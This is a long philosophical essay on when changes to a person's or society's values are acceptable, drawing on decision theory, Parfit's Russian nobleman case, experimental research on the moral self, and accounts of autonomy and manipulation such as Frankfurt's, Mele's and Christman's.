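# Which changes to moral views and preferences are acceptable, and how locking in present-day morality could block moral progress

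## What changes when a moral view or a preference changes?

Value change is a change in what a person or a society fundamentally cares about or holds to be right. People's values change when they grow up, find or lose a religion, or become parents, and societies' values change over generations. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person chooses, disagree about whether basic preferences can change at all. Moral philosophers ask when a moral change is an improvement rather than just a difference. More recently, researchers have asked which changes people ought to welcome or resist, and what a society would lose by making its present values permanent.

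A change of values can look like learning or like corruption, and the two are hard to judge because the person who has changed is often content either way. People also easily confuse changes of values with something simpler, since much of what they call a change of values is only a change of mind about the facts.

### Three ways to stop eating meat

Suppose Anna eats meat every day and then stops. "Anna changed her mind about meat" could describe at least three different events.

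In the simplest version, she reads a report that links meat to heart disease. She already wanted to stay healthy, so this new factual belief leads her to change her diet. Her opinion about whether it is right to eat animals, if she had one, stays the same.

In another version, Anna has always thought it wrong to cause serious pain for a trivial reason, but she assumed that chickens and fish feel very little. She then comes across good evidence that they feel a great deal, and she concludes that eating them is wrong. This time a moral verdict has changed. The new verdict is a derived preference, meaning one that follows from other preferences together with beliefs about the world. Anna's objection to causing pain is the same as before, and she has only learned that it applies to eating chickens and fish, though the change may feel to her like a conversion.

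Or perhaps Anna knew all along that animals suffer and didn't care. Then she comes to care about animals without having learned any new fact. A fundamental preference has changed, one she has for its own sake and not because it follows from anything else she wants.

Decision theorists keep these cases apart with two sets of numbers. A utility measures how much a person wants an outcome, and a probability measures how likely she thinks it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability. Give Anna some invented figures: 10 for a meat meal if the animal did not suffer, −20 for a meat meal if it did, and 4 for a plate of vegetables. If *p* is the probability she gives to the animal having suffered, then

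EU(meat) = 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

and she will eat meat as long as this exceeds 4, which is to say as long as *p* is below 0.2. At *p* = 0.1 the meat meal scores 7 and she orders it. New evidence pushes *p* to 0.9, the score drops to −17, and she stops. None of her utilities has moved. Now take the Anna who always knew. Her *p* was 0.9 from the start, but a meat meal was worth 10 to her whether the animal suffered or not. Then one of the utilities fell from 10 to −20. She ends with exactly the same numbers and the same dinner, and a waiter who saw only her orders could not say which of the two women he was serving.

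As a rough test, a change is derived if Anna's new preference follows from what she already wanted plus the facts she has since learned. But a fact can cause a fundamental change without being a reason for it, so a change that comes after learning something isn't necessarily derived. For example, a sociable person may lose all taste for company after learning that someone they love has died, though the death hardly implies that parties are not worth going to. Anna might likewise come to care a great deal after visiting a slaughterhouse, even if she learned almost nothing there.

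It is impossible to tell from a moral view alone whether it is fundamental. One believer obeys God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands it. If she loses her faith, she will still want to do good. Another does good because she wants to obey God, so losing her faith would also remove her reason to do good. Some preferences are both fundamental and derived. For example, a citizen can value democracy for its own sake and also because he thinks it limits corruption.

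### Refining, developing and replacing a value

A fundamental change can preserve more or less of the old outlook. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change, distinguishes three cases. In refinement, a person comes to hold a more elaborate version of a value they already had. Clara thinks of honesty as not knowingly saying false things, and later extends it to cover deceiving people without saying anything literally false. In development, a person adds a new value without giving up an existing one, as when Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion as well. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. The essay's example is Anna, who takes up a vegetarian diet because her values about the moral standing of animals have changed.

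On Ammann's account, a real change of value must meet two conditions. It must make a substantial difference to how the person reasons and acts, and it must have been able to go another way. Clara could have refined her view of honesty differently, for example by coming to care whether people are honest gladly or only from duty, or by deciding that white lies do not count. If her later view had been the only one she could have reached, it would be more natural to say that a value she already had was unfolding. Someone who acts against her values at gunpoint has not changed them.

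Ammann does not insist that the three kinds are mutually exclusive or cover everything, and they leave out at least one common case, in which a person keeps all her values but changes their order of importance. *Value change*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, includes such re-ordering at every scale, from a single life to a shift between generations. Nickel (2025) notes in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew up a longer list more than fifty years ago, which includes the adoption and abandonment of a value and its spread through a society. Leaving out re-ordering matters for moral questions because two people who both value liberty and loyalty, but rank them in opposite orders, may disagree about nearly every hard case.

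### Whether the old view was mistaken

What it means to ask whether Anna used to be wrong depends on what morality is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists think that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. For a realist, Anna has either discovered something or fallen into error. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, adds that careful and honest thought can still miss the right answer, and that universal agreement would not make an act right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes several kinds of anti-realism. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are not meant to state truths and may simply express attitudes, so Anna has swapped one attitude for another. Error theorists think that such judgements are meant to state truths but never do, so neither of her views was ever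 true. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, as a diamond's price depends on what people think it is worth, unlike its being carbon. Constructivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains, hold that moral truths are not independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. They would ask whether Anna's new view would survive the right kind of reasoning, and some of them accept that moral truths can change as deliberation goes on. Philosophers dispute whether constructivism is a form of realism, a form of anti-realism, or neither.

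We can ask which changes are acceptable without first settling whether moral realism is true. Anti-realists can also prefer some changes to others and care a great deal about how they came about. Realism helps less than one might hope, because if moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about them at once, including the reformer and the people she wants to reform.

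### The missing standpoint

Whether the change was a good one for the Anna who always knew that animals suffer depends on which of her utilities we use to judge it. By her old utilities, a meat meal was worth 10 and a vegetable meal 4, so every vegetarian dinner is 6 points worse and the change is a loss. By her new utilities, a meat meal is worth −17 and a vegetable meal 4, so every vegetarian dinner is 21 points better and the change is a large gain. Both calculations are correct. They conflict because the change altered the measure itself, and there is no neutral measure to decide between them.

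The conflict does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a person's utilities change while her beliefs and options stay the same, and the change affects the world only through her choice of act. She will then choose whichever act scores highest on her new utilities. On her old utilities, that act can at best tie with the one she would otherwise have chosen, and often it will score lower. So someone who ranks futures strictly by her present utilities never has a reason to want them to change and often has a reason to prevent it. Ammann notes that in standard expected utility theory, a change of values can only count as undesirable or as a failure of rationality.

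Approval afterwards is no better as evidence. People tend to judge a change by the values it gave them, and by those values the change tends to look fine, whether it came from an argument, a propaganda campaign or a brain injury. If later approval were enough to justify a change, the most thorough indoctrination would be the best justified.

This is only a tendency. People have preferences about their own preferences, and sometimes the old standard favours the change. The philosopher Agnes Callard has written about aspiration, in which someone tries to come to care about a thing, such as fine cooking or courage, whose value she can so far see only dimly. An addict may hate the craving he has acquired, so his later self does not approve of the change either. And Bob may have valued courage without objecting to compassion. The difficulty is greatest when one value replaces another, and it can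 then become a practical problem for other people. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) considers people in the later stages of dementia who have lost their connection to things that used to be important to them. Their carers must act in their best interests and decide whether to follow what the person valued before or how the person sees things now. The rule "Do what she would want" does not help, because it is unclear whether it refers to her earlier wants or her present ones.

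Even if the moral facts provide the neutral measure, as a realist will reply, Anna has to work out what they are using the moral judgement she has at the time, which is one of the things that changed. Societies are in a worse position than Anna, who can at least remember what she used to think. After a few generations nobody holds the old view, and the only people left to assess the change grew up with its results.

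### Should only instrumental values change?

One objection is that the problem should never come up. Many writers call derived preferences instrumental values and fundamental ones terminal values. According to this objection, instrumental values should change freely as people learn about the world, but terminal values should stay the same, because changing them means giving up on what one cares about most. On this view, any change of values that seems like a good idea will turn out to be a better strategy for achieving one's existing terminal values.

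Ammann offers two such examples. A man who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because he believes it contains some, and loses interest when he learns that it is empty. Garry comes to love poetry, but perhaps he has only found a new way to get pleasure, which he had wanted all along. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went much further in 1977 and proposed that everyone has the same stable tastes. In their model, a heroin addict has always wanted "euphoria", and followers of fashion have always wanted social distinction, which requires different clothes as fashions change.

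The thesis that people's values are fixed is hard to believe as a description of people. Anyone can protect it by adding a deeper value whenever a shallower one changes, and Ammann objects that a theory which can absorb every possible change explains nothing. Knowing that Garry pursues pleasure, for example, doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz. To make heroin fit the thesis, Stigler and Becker had to add the assumptions that euphoria now makes euphoria more costly later and that demand for it barely responds to the cost. It is simpler to suppose that a drug can change what people want by acting on the brain, and that growing up can change it too. A milder thesis, that deep values change less often than shallow ones, is quite plausible, since the wish not to go hungry outlasts most tastes in food, but it still allows deep values to change.

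The objection is stronger as advice. Perhaps people are muddled about their terminal values, and should work out what they are and then keep them. But almost nobody has a clear list of terminal values. Clara could not have put "honesty" on hers without deciding whether it covers misleading truths, which her earlier view did not settle. She would have had to choose among several reasonable ways to refine her values, and that is already the kind of change the list was meant to rule out.

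People can also face situations that no one's existing values cover. Ammann argues that human minds are limited, so the world will always contain things a person has never thought about, and she can have no settled attitude to them until she meets them. Reliable contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that earlier generations had not had to answer in that form, and artificial wombs may raise new questions about parenthood. Ammann concludes that only a genuine change of values could give someone a stance on a genuinely new situation.

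That conclusion is too strong. Someone whose only terminal value is that there be less suffering can apply it to artificial wombs without changing anything, because it is general enough to cover cases she never imagined. But few people have values like that, and even she would eventually have to decide what counts as suffering in an insect, which does not look like a purely factual question. The argument holds for the values people actually have, though a mind with very orderly values might be an exception.

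A defender of fixed values can take a position that is easier to defend and fix only a value about change itself, for instance that one's other values should change through honest reflection and never through manipulation. This is sensible, but it gives up most of the original objection, since it allows nearly everything else a person cares about to change. It also requires an account of which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable.

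Without a neutral standpoint, people can make two opposite errors. They can accept a corrupting change because those who went through it are now happy with the result, or prevent a good change because it looks like a loss by present standards. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann proposes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes, meaning those that come about by an unacceptable process, nor obstruct legitimate ones. Pursuing either aim makes the other harder to achieve. If Anna rejects every change that conflicts with her earlier values, she is safe from propaganda, but she will also never come to care about animals, even if she should. A society that made its present values permanent would impose the same limit on everyone who came later.

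## When does a change of values make someone a different moral agent?

Without a neutral measure of whether a change of values is good, one might ask whether the person survives it. Perhaps a change is growth if Anna survives it and corruption if it replaces her with someone else. On this proposal, a change of values can produce a different moral agent, meaning someone with different core moral commitments, even if the body and most of the memories stay the same. If so, Anna could reject some changes for much the same reason that she avoids being killed.

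### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his "later self".

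In middle age he does lose his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and releases her from her promise. Normally that would be enough, because we think the person who received a promise can waive it unless something clouds their judgement. If a smoker has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, for example, the friend can ignore him when he begs for one. But Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly and that his wife knows it. If she still feels bound, it must be because she thinks the man releasing her is not, in some sense, the man she made the promise to. She may feel that revoking the document would betray the young man she married.

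### Identity as a matter of degree

Whether her feeling makes sense depends on what it takes to be the same person over time. Most of us seem to believe that any future person must be either me or someone else. Parfit calls one explanation of this belief the Simple View, on which identity is a deep further fact, beyond any links of body and mind, and holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, identity just consists in those links, which can be stronger or weaker.

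Parfit sets the bodily links aside as morally trivial and distinguishes two mental relations, connectedness and continuity. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of the direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same character trait. Continuity requires only a chain of such links. A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a certain day when she was seven. She still has continuity of memory with the girl she was then if, on every day in between, she remembered the day before.

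Parfit compares people to nations. It may be unclear whether the same nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far the people and the political system changed, there is nothing left to find out. Historians can speak of one England or of several, and on the Complex View we can speak of one husband or of two successive selves. This is partly a choice of words, though Parfit thinks "two selves" may sometimes be more accurate.

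The Complex View affects how much blame a person deserves. Parfit suggests that a convict who is only weakly connected to his earlier self who committed the crime may deserve less punishment, or perhaps none, much as an accomplice deserves less if he played a smaller part. Society could still detain him to reform him or protect other people. If connections generally weaken with time, this is also an argument for statutes of limitations. Parfit thinks that forgetting alone is probably not enough, and that changes of character matter more.

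I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise you that I will help a third person. But it is less clear that I can promise on behalf of my own later selves, because I can plausibly bind only myself. And if I made a promise to your earlier self, you may be unable to release me from it, just as nobody can release me from a promise to a dead man that I would look after his children. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes these conclusions more plausible, not that they strictly follow from it.

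The same reasoning causes trouble for the nobleman's plan. His wife has grown older too. If she has changed as much as he has, her earlier self made the promise, and perhaps an earlier self could not bind her. The plan therefore works best if she has changed much less than her husband. Also, if the middle-aged man is somebody else, the young socialist may have given away another man's inheritance.

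### What people treat as the same person

Parfit counts memories, intentions and character traits as links without ranking them, but the nobleman thinks his moral ideals matter most. Psychologists have tested whether other people agree with the nobleman. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

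| What the operation changed | Average disagreement that he is still Jim |
|---|---|
| Nothing in how he thinks or acts | 2.3 |
| He cannot recognise objects | 2.7 |
| He has lost his memories | 3.7 |
| He has lost all his desires | 3.7 |
| He has lost his moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average rating past neutral. Strohminger and Nichols found the same pattern when they asked 209 people how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. On average, participants said that losing a moral trait would change the person by 61%, compared with 52% for personality traits such as shyness and 39% for memories. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years. To them, every moral change on the list, such as becoming cruel or honest, seemed to alter the friend's true self more than any change in memory, tastes or intelligence did.

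These judgements are about strangers in stories, and some of the stories are fantastical. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore turned to real patients. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, through online support groups for the families and friends of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Participants answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

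Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed and those with ALS the least, a very large difference of 1.54 standard deviations. Alzheimer's patients seemed more changed than ALS patients by 1.05 standard deviations and less changed than frontotemporal patients by 0.45. The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so severity of illness alone does not explain these differences. In a statistical model covering all the patients, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 in perceived identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and Strohminger and Nichols detected no effect of memory loss.

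I would not put much weight on the exact sizes. The same relative reported both the moral change and the change in identity, at a single point in time, and a woman who feels that she no longer knows her husband may rate him as less loyal for that reason. The volunteers also came from support groups. When Strohminger and Nichols asked whether the patient was still the same person underneath, even relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia gave an average of 2.99 out of 5. That is the middle of the scale, so on average they did not clearly report that the patient had become someone else.

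These studies also differ from the nobleman's case. After his operation, Jim can no longer tell right from wrong, so he has arguably stopped being a moral agent at all. The nobleman has replaced his convictions with others and can defend either set. Someone could think that a person survives a change of politics but not the loss of their conscience.

### Improvement and decline

The patients' conditions and Jim's lost conscience are both changes for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether the direction of the change matters. Gage was a railway worker whose friends reportedly called him "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848. Historians dispute parts of the story, but Tobia only needed a simplified version. Half of his 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and the other half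 read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks that Phineas has changed but is the same person (1), or Bart, who thinks that Phineas no longer exists and a different person has taken his place (7).

The average was 3.26 for the decline and 2.61 for the improvement, a fairly modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each story at random, the reader of the decline would lean further towards Bart about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

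Tobia found much the same with the nobleman. Another 140 people read either Parfit's story or a reversed one, in which a young anti-socialist ties up his land so that the peasants will never get it and later wants to give it to them. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversal, a difference Tobia reports as 0.40 standard deviations. That number is approximate because his printed figures for this experiment are slightly inconsistent. He used Parfit's later version, from 1984, in which the young man calls his later self "corrupted". Parfit's earlier version lacks that word, which makes the moral judgement rather easier to miss.

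One explanation is that people believe in a good "true self". George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people tend to see another person's authentic core as morally good, as Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) summarise. Someone with this belief would see a man who becomes kind as revealing his true self and a man who becomes cruel as losing it. *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, 2018) adds that the belief seems to work in similar ways across cultures, citing research that De Freitas led on misanthropes and on three cultures that stress interdependence. These findings concern what people believe and do not show that anyone has a good core. Many psychologists doubt that true selves exist, as Poth notes in *The psychology behind "Just be yourself"*.

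The asymmetry is also less regular than this suggests. In the pill experiment, people judged that curing someone of psychopathy would change them by 74% on average, and that removing their empathy would change them by 64%. If improvement only revealed the real person, the cure should have scored lower. In another of Strohminger and Nichols's experiments, 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body and thought evil was almost as likely to move with it as honesty (5.3 and 5.4 out of 7). *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that Jesse Prinz and Nichols found in 2016 that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. It also reports that the emphasis on morality shrinks or disappears in people who score high on a measure of psychopathy. A replication of Newman, Bloom and Knobe's study, with about 800 participants, also measured the "surface self". *Reply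 to decision letter #372* gives average ratings of 47.4 for good changes and 47.6 for bad ones, so people did not see bad changes as more superficial.

Morality may not be what drives these judgements. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose ran three studies, one about an injured hacker called Stanley, in which they separately varied whether someone kept his purpose and whether he kept his moral character. They concluded that only purpose directly affected judgements of identity. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* proposes another explanation, that a trait matters to identity if people think many of the person's other traits depend on it. Kindness might matter a lot because so much else about a person seems to depend on it. There is good evidence that people give moral traits a lot of weight, but it is less clear why they do.

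### Do people mean it literally?

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many of these experiments confuse identity with similarity. Two new copies of a book are alike but are not the same object, and a copy remains the same object after a child scribbles on every page. Philosophers call this strict sameness numerical identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, it depends on whether the earlier and later beings are one thing or two. Participants who call a cruel man "a different person" may mean only that he is very unlike his old self.

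De Freitas and colleagues reply that similarity cannot explain why people more readily call a man the same person after he goes from cruel to kind than after he goes from kind to cruel, since he changes by the same amount in both cases. The researchers also think that Gage's family meant what they said. In their view, the fact that such a man keeps his birthday and his tax bill shows only that his legal identity has survived.

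In their rejoinder, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept the asymmetry and even the explanation that people believe in a good true self. People who think the goodness was there all along will see its emergence as a smaller change. But they argue that someone can change greatly and still be the same person. People who say "I'm not myself today" don't mean that they have died. If surgeons moved a man's brain into a dead man's body, we would give the person who woke up a new legal identity, but nobody proposes doing that for a man who has turned to crime.

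I think Starmans and Bloom have the stronger case. Tobia's question was explicit: Bart's position was that one person had died and another now existed, and the average answer in all four groups was on Art's side. The direction of the change does influence people, but it only moves them from fairly sure that he is the same man to slightly less sure. The sliding scales in the pill and old-friend experiments are weaker evidence, since a person who is "61% changed" has, on the most natural reading, survived. Urminsky and Bartels defend the wider research by pointing out that most people do not usually think about numerical identity alone. That seems right, so we may learn a good deal from the experiments about when people feel that they have lost someone, even if we learn little about when someone has ceased to exist.

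### Why the test goes in a circle

If we use the feeling of lost identity as a test anyway, Anna should welcome changes that leave her feeling like herself and resist those that would make her someone else.

Suppose the nobleman's wife is still a socialist, and his father thinks socialism is a childish illness. They agree on every psychological fact about him, including what he remembers, what he has stopped believing and how quickly he changed, but she says the man she married is gone, while his father says the boy has finally become himself. They disagree about who he is only because they disagree about who should have the land, so neither can use the claim about identity to persuade the other. Even Tobia's labels depend on such a view, since giving the land to the peasants is an improvement only if the peasants ought to have it. Strohminger and Nichols note earlier findings that people's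 own moral beliefs affect which changes they attribute to someone's true self.

So the test is circular. If a change feels like becoming oneself because it seems good, the feeling is no further reason to think the change is good. The test would only reflect the moral views of whoever applies it. A committed racist would feel that a friend who gave up racism had betrayed his true self, and by this test the racist would be right.

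According to Tobia, if the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, then it has been distorting our intuitions about cases like Gage and the nobleman, and we should trust those intuitions less. If direction does matter, then moral norms are part of identity, and identity cannot be a neutral basis for judgements about blame and obligation.

The second option also has odd results. Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes Charlie, a man with a mental disability, extremely intelligent, and the effect later wears off. Many readers feel that the operation brings out the real Charlie and that his decline is a kind of death. But if the improvement preserved him and the decline destroyed him, then the original Charlie is the same person as a genius he hardly resembles, and a different person from the nearly identical man at the end.

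We can avoid the circle by returning to connectedness and counting links without asking whether they are good, but then the test no longer distinguishes growth from corruption. John Newton, the slave trader who later turned against the trade, would fail it as badly as an opponent of the trade who became a slave trader, because both changes break the same number of links. The same problem arises for societies. After two centuries, a society's connections to its past are weak whether it has abolished slavery or introduced it, because everyone has died and most institutions have changed.

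Connectedness may still matter for other purposes. It could affect how much an old man deserves to suffer for a crime he committed in his youth, or whether an advance directive (instructions about future medical care) should bind a patient who has changed profoundly. It may also give people a personal reason to be wary of very large changes, including good ones. But that reason doesn't settle whether a change is acceptable. Few of us would advise a murderer to stay as he is, even if he could only become decent by becoming someone else.

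### Twenty small steps

Even for those other purposes, we would need to know how much change makes someone a different moral agent, and we cannot determine that from connectedness.

Suppose the nobleman has twenty core moral commitments at 25. Each year he gives up one of the original twenty and takes on a new one, which he keeps, so by 45 he has none of the originals. But from one birthday to the next he keeps nineteen of his twenty commitments, and no sensible person would say he had become someone else over that year.

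Now consider three claims:

1. He is the same moral agent at each age as he was the year before.
2. If A is the same agent as B, and B is the same agent as C, then A is the same agent as C.
3. At 45 he is not the same agent as he was at 25.

These claims cannot all be true. By applying the second claim to each year in turn, we can get from 25 to 26, then to 27, and eventually to 45. Each claim looks reasonable, so we should check what we would lose by giving one up.

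To reject the first claim, we must find a year in which losing one of his twenty commitments made him a different agent. Suppose he remains the same agent as long as he keeps at least half of his original commitments. Then he is the same agent at 35, with ten left, and a different one at 36, with nine. His wife could accept his release the day before his thirty-sixth birthday but not on the birthday itself. Connectedness gives us no reason to set the threshold at ten rather than nine or eleven.

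The rule of half also conflicts with the second claim. At 35 he shares ten commitments with himself at 25, and the ten he has gained since then with himself at 45. By the rule, he is the same agent at 35 as at 25, and the same at 45 as at 35, but not the same at 45 as at 25. Identity doesn't allow this, although a relation like "lives near" does. Any threshold short of complete agreement will cause the same problem if the chain of changes is long enough.

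We could reject the third claim and rely on continuity, since an unbroken chain connects the person at 25 to the person at 45. But such chains connect nearly everyone to their earlier selves. The nobleman would then still be the same agent and could release his wife from her promise, and no gradual change, however large, could make anyone a different agent.

Perhaps the commitments should not count equally. The nobleman would say that giving the land away matters more than the other nineteen combined. But he could lose that ideal in small steps too, by deciding to keep the house, then the orchard, then one field after another. Someone also has to decide which commitments are essential. If the nobleman decides at 25, he lets the values he holds then overrule his later ones, and he may well choose differently at 45.

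A sudden change seems easier to judge than a gradual one, because an injury such as an iron rod through the brain can break most of the psychological links between a person's earlier and later selves in an afternoon. But if such a break is what makes someone a new agent, the answer depends on how fast the person changes. A man who became cruel overnight would count as a new agent, even though he would have counted as the same agent if he had become equally cruel over twenty years.

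The nobleman at 25 and at 45 may still differ morally, just as noon differs from midnight even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. The natural response is to accept that being the same moral agent is a matter of degree and to let other things vary with it. Parfit, for example, suggests that a convict might deserve less punishment as his connections to the crime weaken. This works reasonably well for punishment, which can be longer or shorter, but less well for the nobleman's wife, who must either sign the paper or refuse. She could adopt a cut-off, as the law does when it sets an age of majority, but she would need other reasons for choosing one, such as what the peasants have been led to expect or how unfair it is to hold a man for ever to what he wanted at 25.

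She would probably also want to know how he lost his ideals. He might have spent twenty years reading, arguing and watching land reforms fail, or his relatives might have worn him down with flattery and threats. The young man and the middle-aged man could be exactly the same in both stories, with the same number of links between them.

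## Which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable?

The nobleman's wife has a good reason to ask how her husband lost his ideals. If only some ways of changing a person's values are acceptable, she can use the answer to judge the change without first deciding whether socialism is right. Ammann calls an acceptable change "legitimate", a term from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, even if it governs badly.

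### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann's main examples are about jazz. Daniel finds jazz so dull that he falls asleep at a concert with a friend who loves it. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a website's recommender system, the software that decides which videos to show next, keeps suggesting videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is reading books on jazz and going to concerts.

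Loving jazz is harmless, and all three end up loving it, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. Ammann thinks the acceptability of a change depends mainly on how far the person determined the process, and on whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first few meetings, but after that the cult exploited her psychology so that she could hardly turn back. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never went looking for jazz, the company runs the system mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* points out that AI systems have a growing capacity to influence people's values, so cases like this may become more common.

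It is unclear what counts as being able to stop. Daniel can stop going to concerts, but once he loves jazz he probably can't decide to find it dull again, so the criterion has to be control over the process, not the ability to undo its result. The ability to stop is also only useful to someone who might still want to use it. Suppose the cult never locks its doors. By the third month Elsa is free to leave but doesn't want to, because the cult has already changed the values she would use to decide. If that counted as being able to stop, the most effective indoctrination would pass the test. The test should therefore be whether she could have stopped while she still had some reason to.

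The criterion also rules out some changes that might be good. Ammann accepts that it would normally be illegitimate to press a button that instantly turned everyone in the world against war, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse. Other cases suggest that a person need not be able to stop the process at every moment. A smoker who checks into a clinic that will not let him out for two weeks has given up the power to stop, but he used his own judgement to do so, and few people would say the clinic had corrupted him. Self-determination therefore seems to be the more important half of the criterion.

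Ammann presents this account as a starting point. It leaves open what it means for Elsa, rather than the cult, to determine what happens to her. Philosophers have written about this question for decades under the name "autonomy", or self-government.

### Approving of one's own desires

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at how a person's desires are arranged. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting the craving not to move one to act. An unwilling addict has both, so when he takes the drug he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act.

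Frankfurt's account explains how a desire in one's own head can feel alien, without assuming that any desire is good or bad. Daniel's love of jazz is his own because he is glad to have it. But a competent cult will also make Elsa glad to have the desires it gives her. Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it depends only on how a person's mind is arranged when she acts. A brainwasher can arrange a mind in whatever way the account requires.

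The philosopher Alfred Mele has an example that is hard for Frankfurt to explain, quoted in Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*. Sally was petty and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but she worked hard to improve and became so gentle that seriously hurting someone was not an option for her. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her gentle values and implants new ones, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds no good reason to resist it, so she plans the murder and kills him that afternoon. The psychologists restore her old values the next night. Mele stipulates that Sally has no reservations about her desire during the day, so she meets Frankfurt's conditions. Yet Mele thinks she is not morally responsible for killing George, and most participants in some experiments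 on similar cases seem to agree.

If Sally also had to approve of her approval, the psychologists could implant that too, and she would need a still higher level of approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics charge that this leads to an infinite regress. They also find it unclear what "identifying" with a desire means. If it only means admitting that the desire is part of me, an addict can identify with his addiction. If it means approving of the desire, my laziness is not mine, because I don't approve of it.

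Frankfurt's defenders can insist that Sally is responsible. Many of them are compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. They may argue that everyone's character has causes outside their control, so it should not matter whether those causes were psychologists or parents. Mele replies that the psychologists reversed a character that Sally had largely made for herself. Somebody whose character was designed from the beginning has lost nothing of that kind, so we can excuse Sally without excusing everybody.

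Mele is concerned with blame, which is slightly different from whether a change is acceptable. If the psychologists had made Sally kind overnight when she was a cruel teenager, nobody would need to excuse her kind acts, but the psychologists would still have had no right to change her in that way.

Philosophers disagree about why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two explanations: that they lack ultimate control over what they do, and that manipulation has damaged their ability to think and choose. A test of value change can't require ultimate control, because no one has it, including Daniel. Damage explains well what the drugs did to Elsa, but it fits Sally's case less well, because she plans her murder competently. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that a particular kind of freedom, which he calls social autonomy,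 is essential to understanding what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination. He argues that it also explains the more fanciful cases.

Mele thinks that people who have been manipulated can still be responsible for what they do. He imagines Mabel, who can immediately undo any change that manipulators make to her mind. If she leaves a change in place, she is plausibly responsible for what she does next. The case is close to Ammann's idea that people should be able to correct course, although Mabel has far more power to do so than any real person.

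### Would she have resisted?

John Christman defined autonomy partly by how a person's desires developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991 for a desire to be autonomous. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

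These conditions give the right answer about Sally, who was asleep and would certainly have resisted if she had known. They also give the right answer about Elsa, because even if she watched the cult at work and didn't object, the drugs and pressure would explain why.

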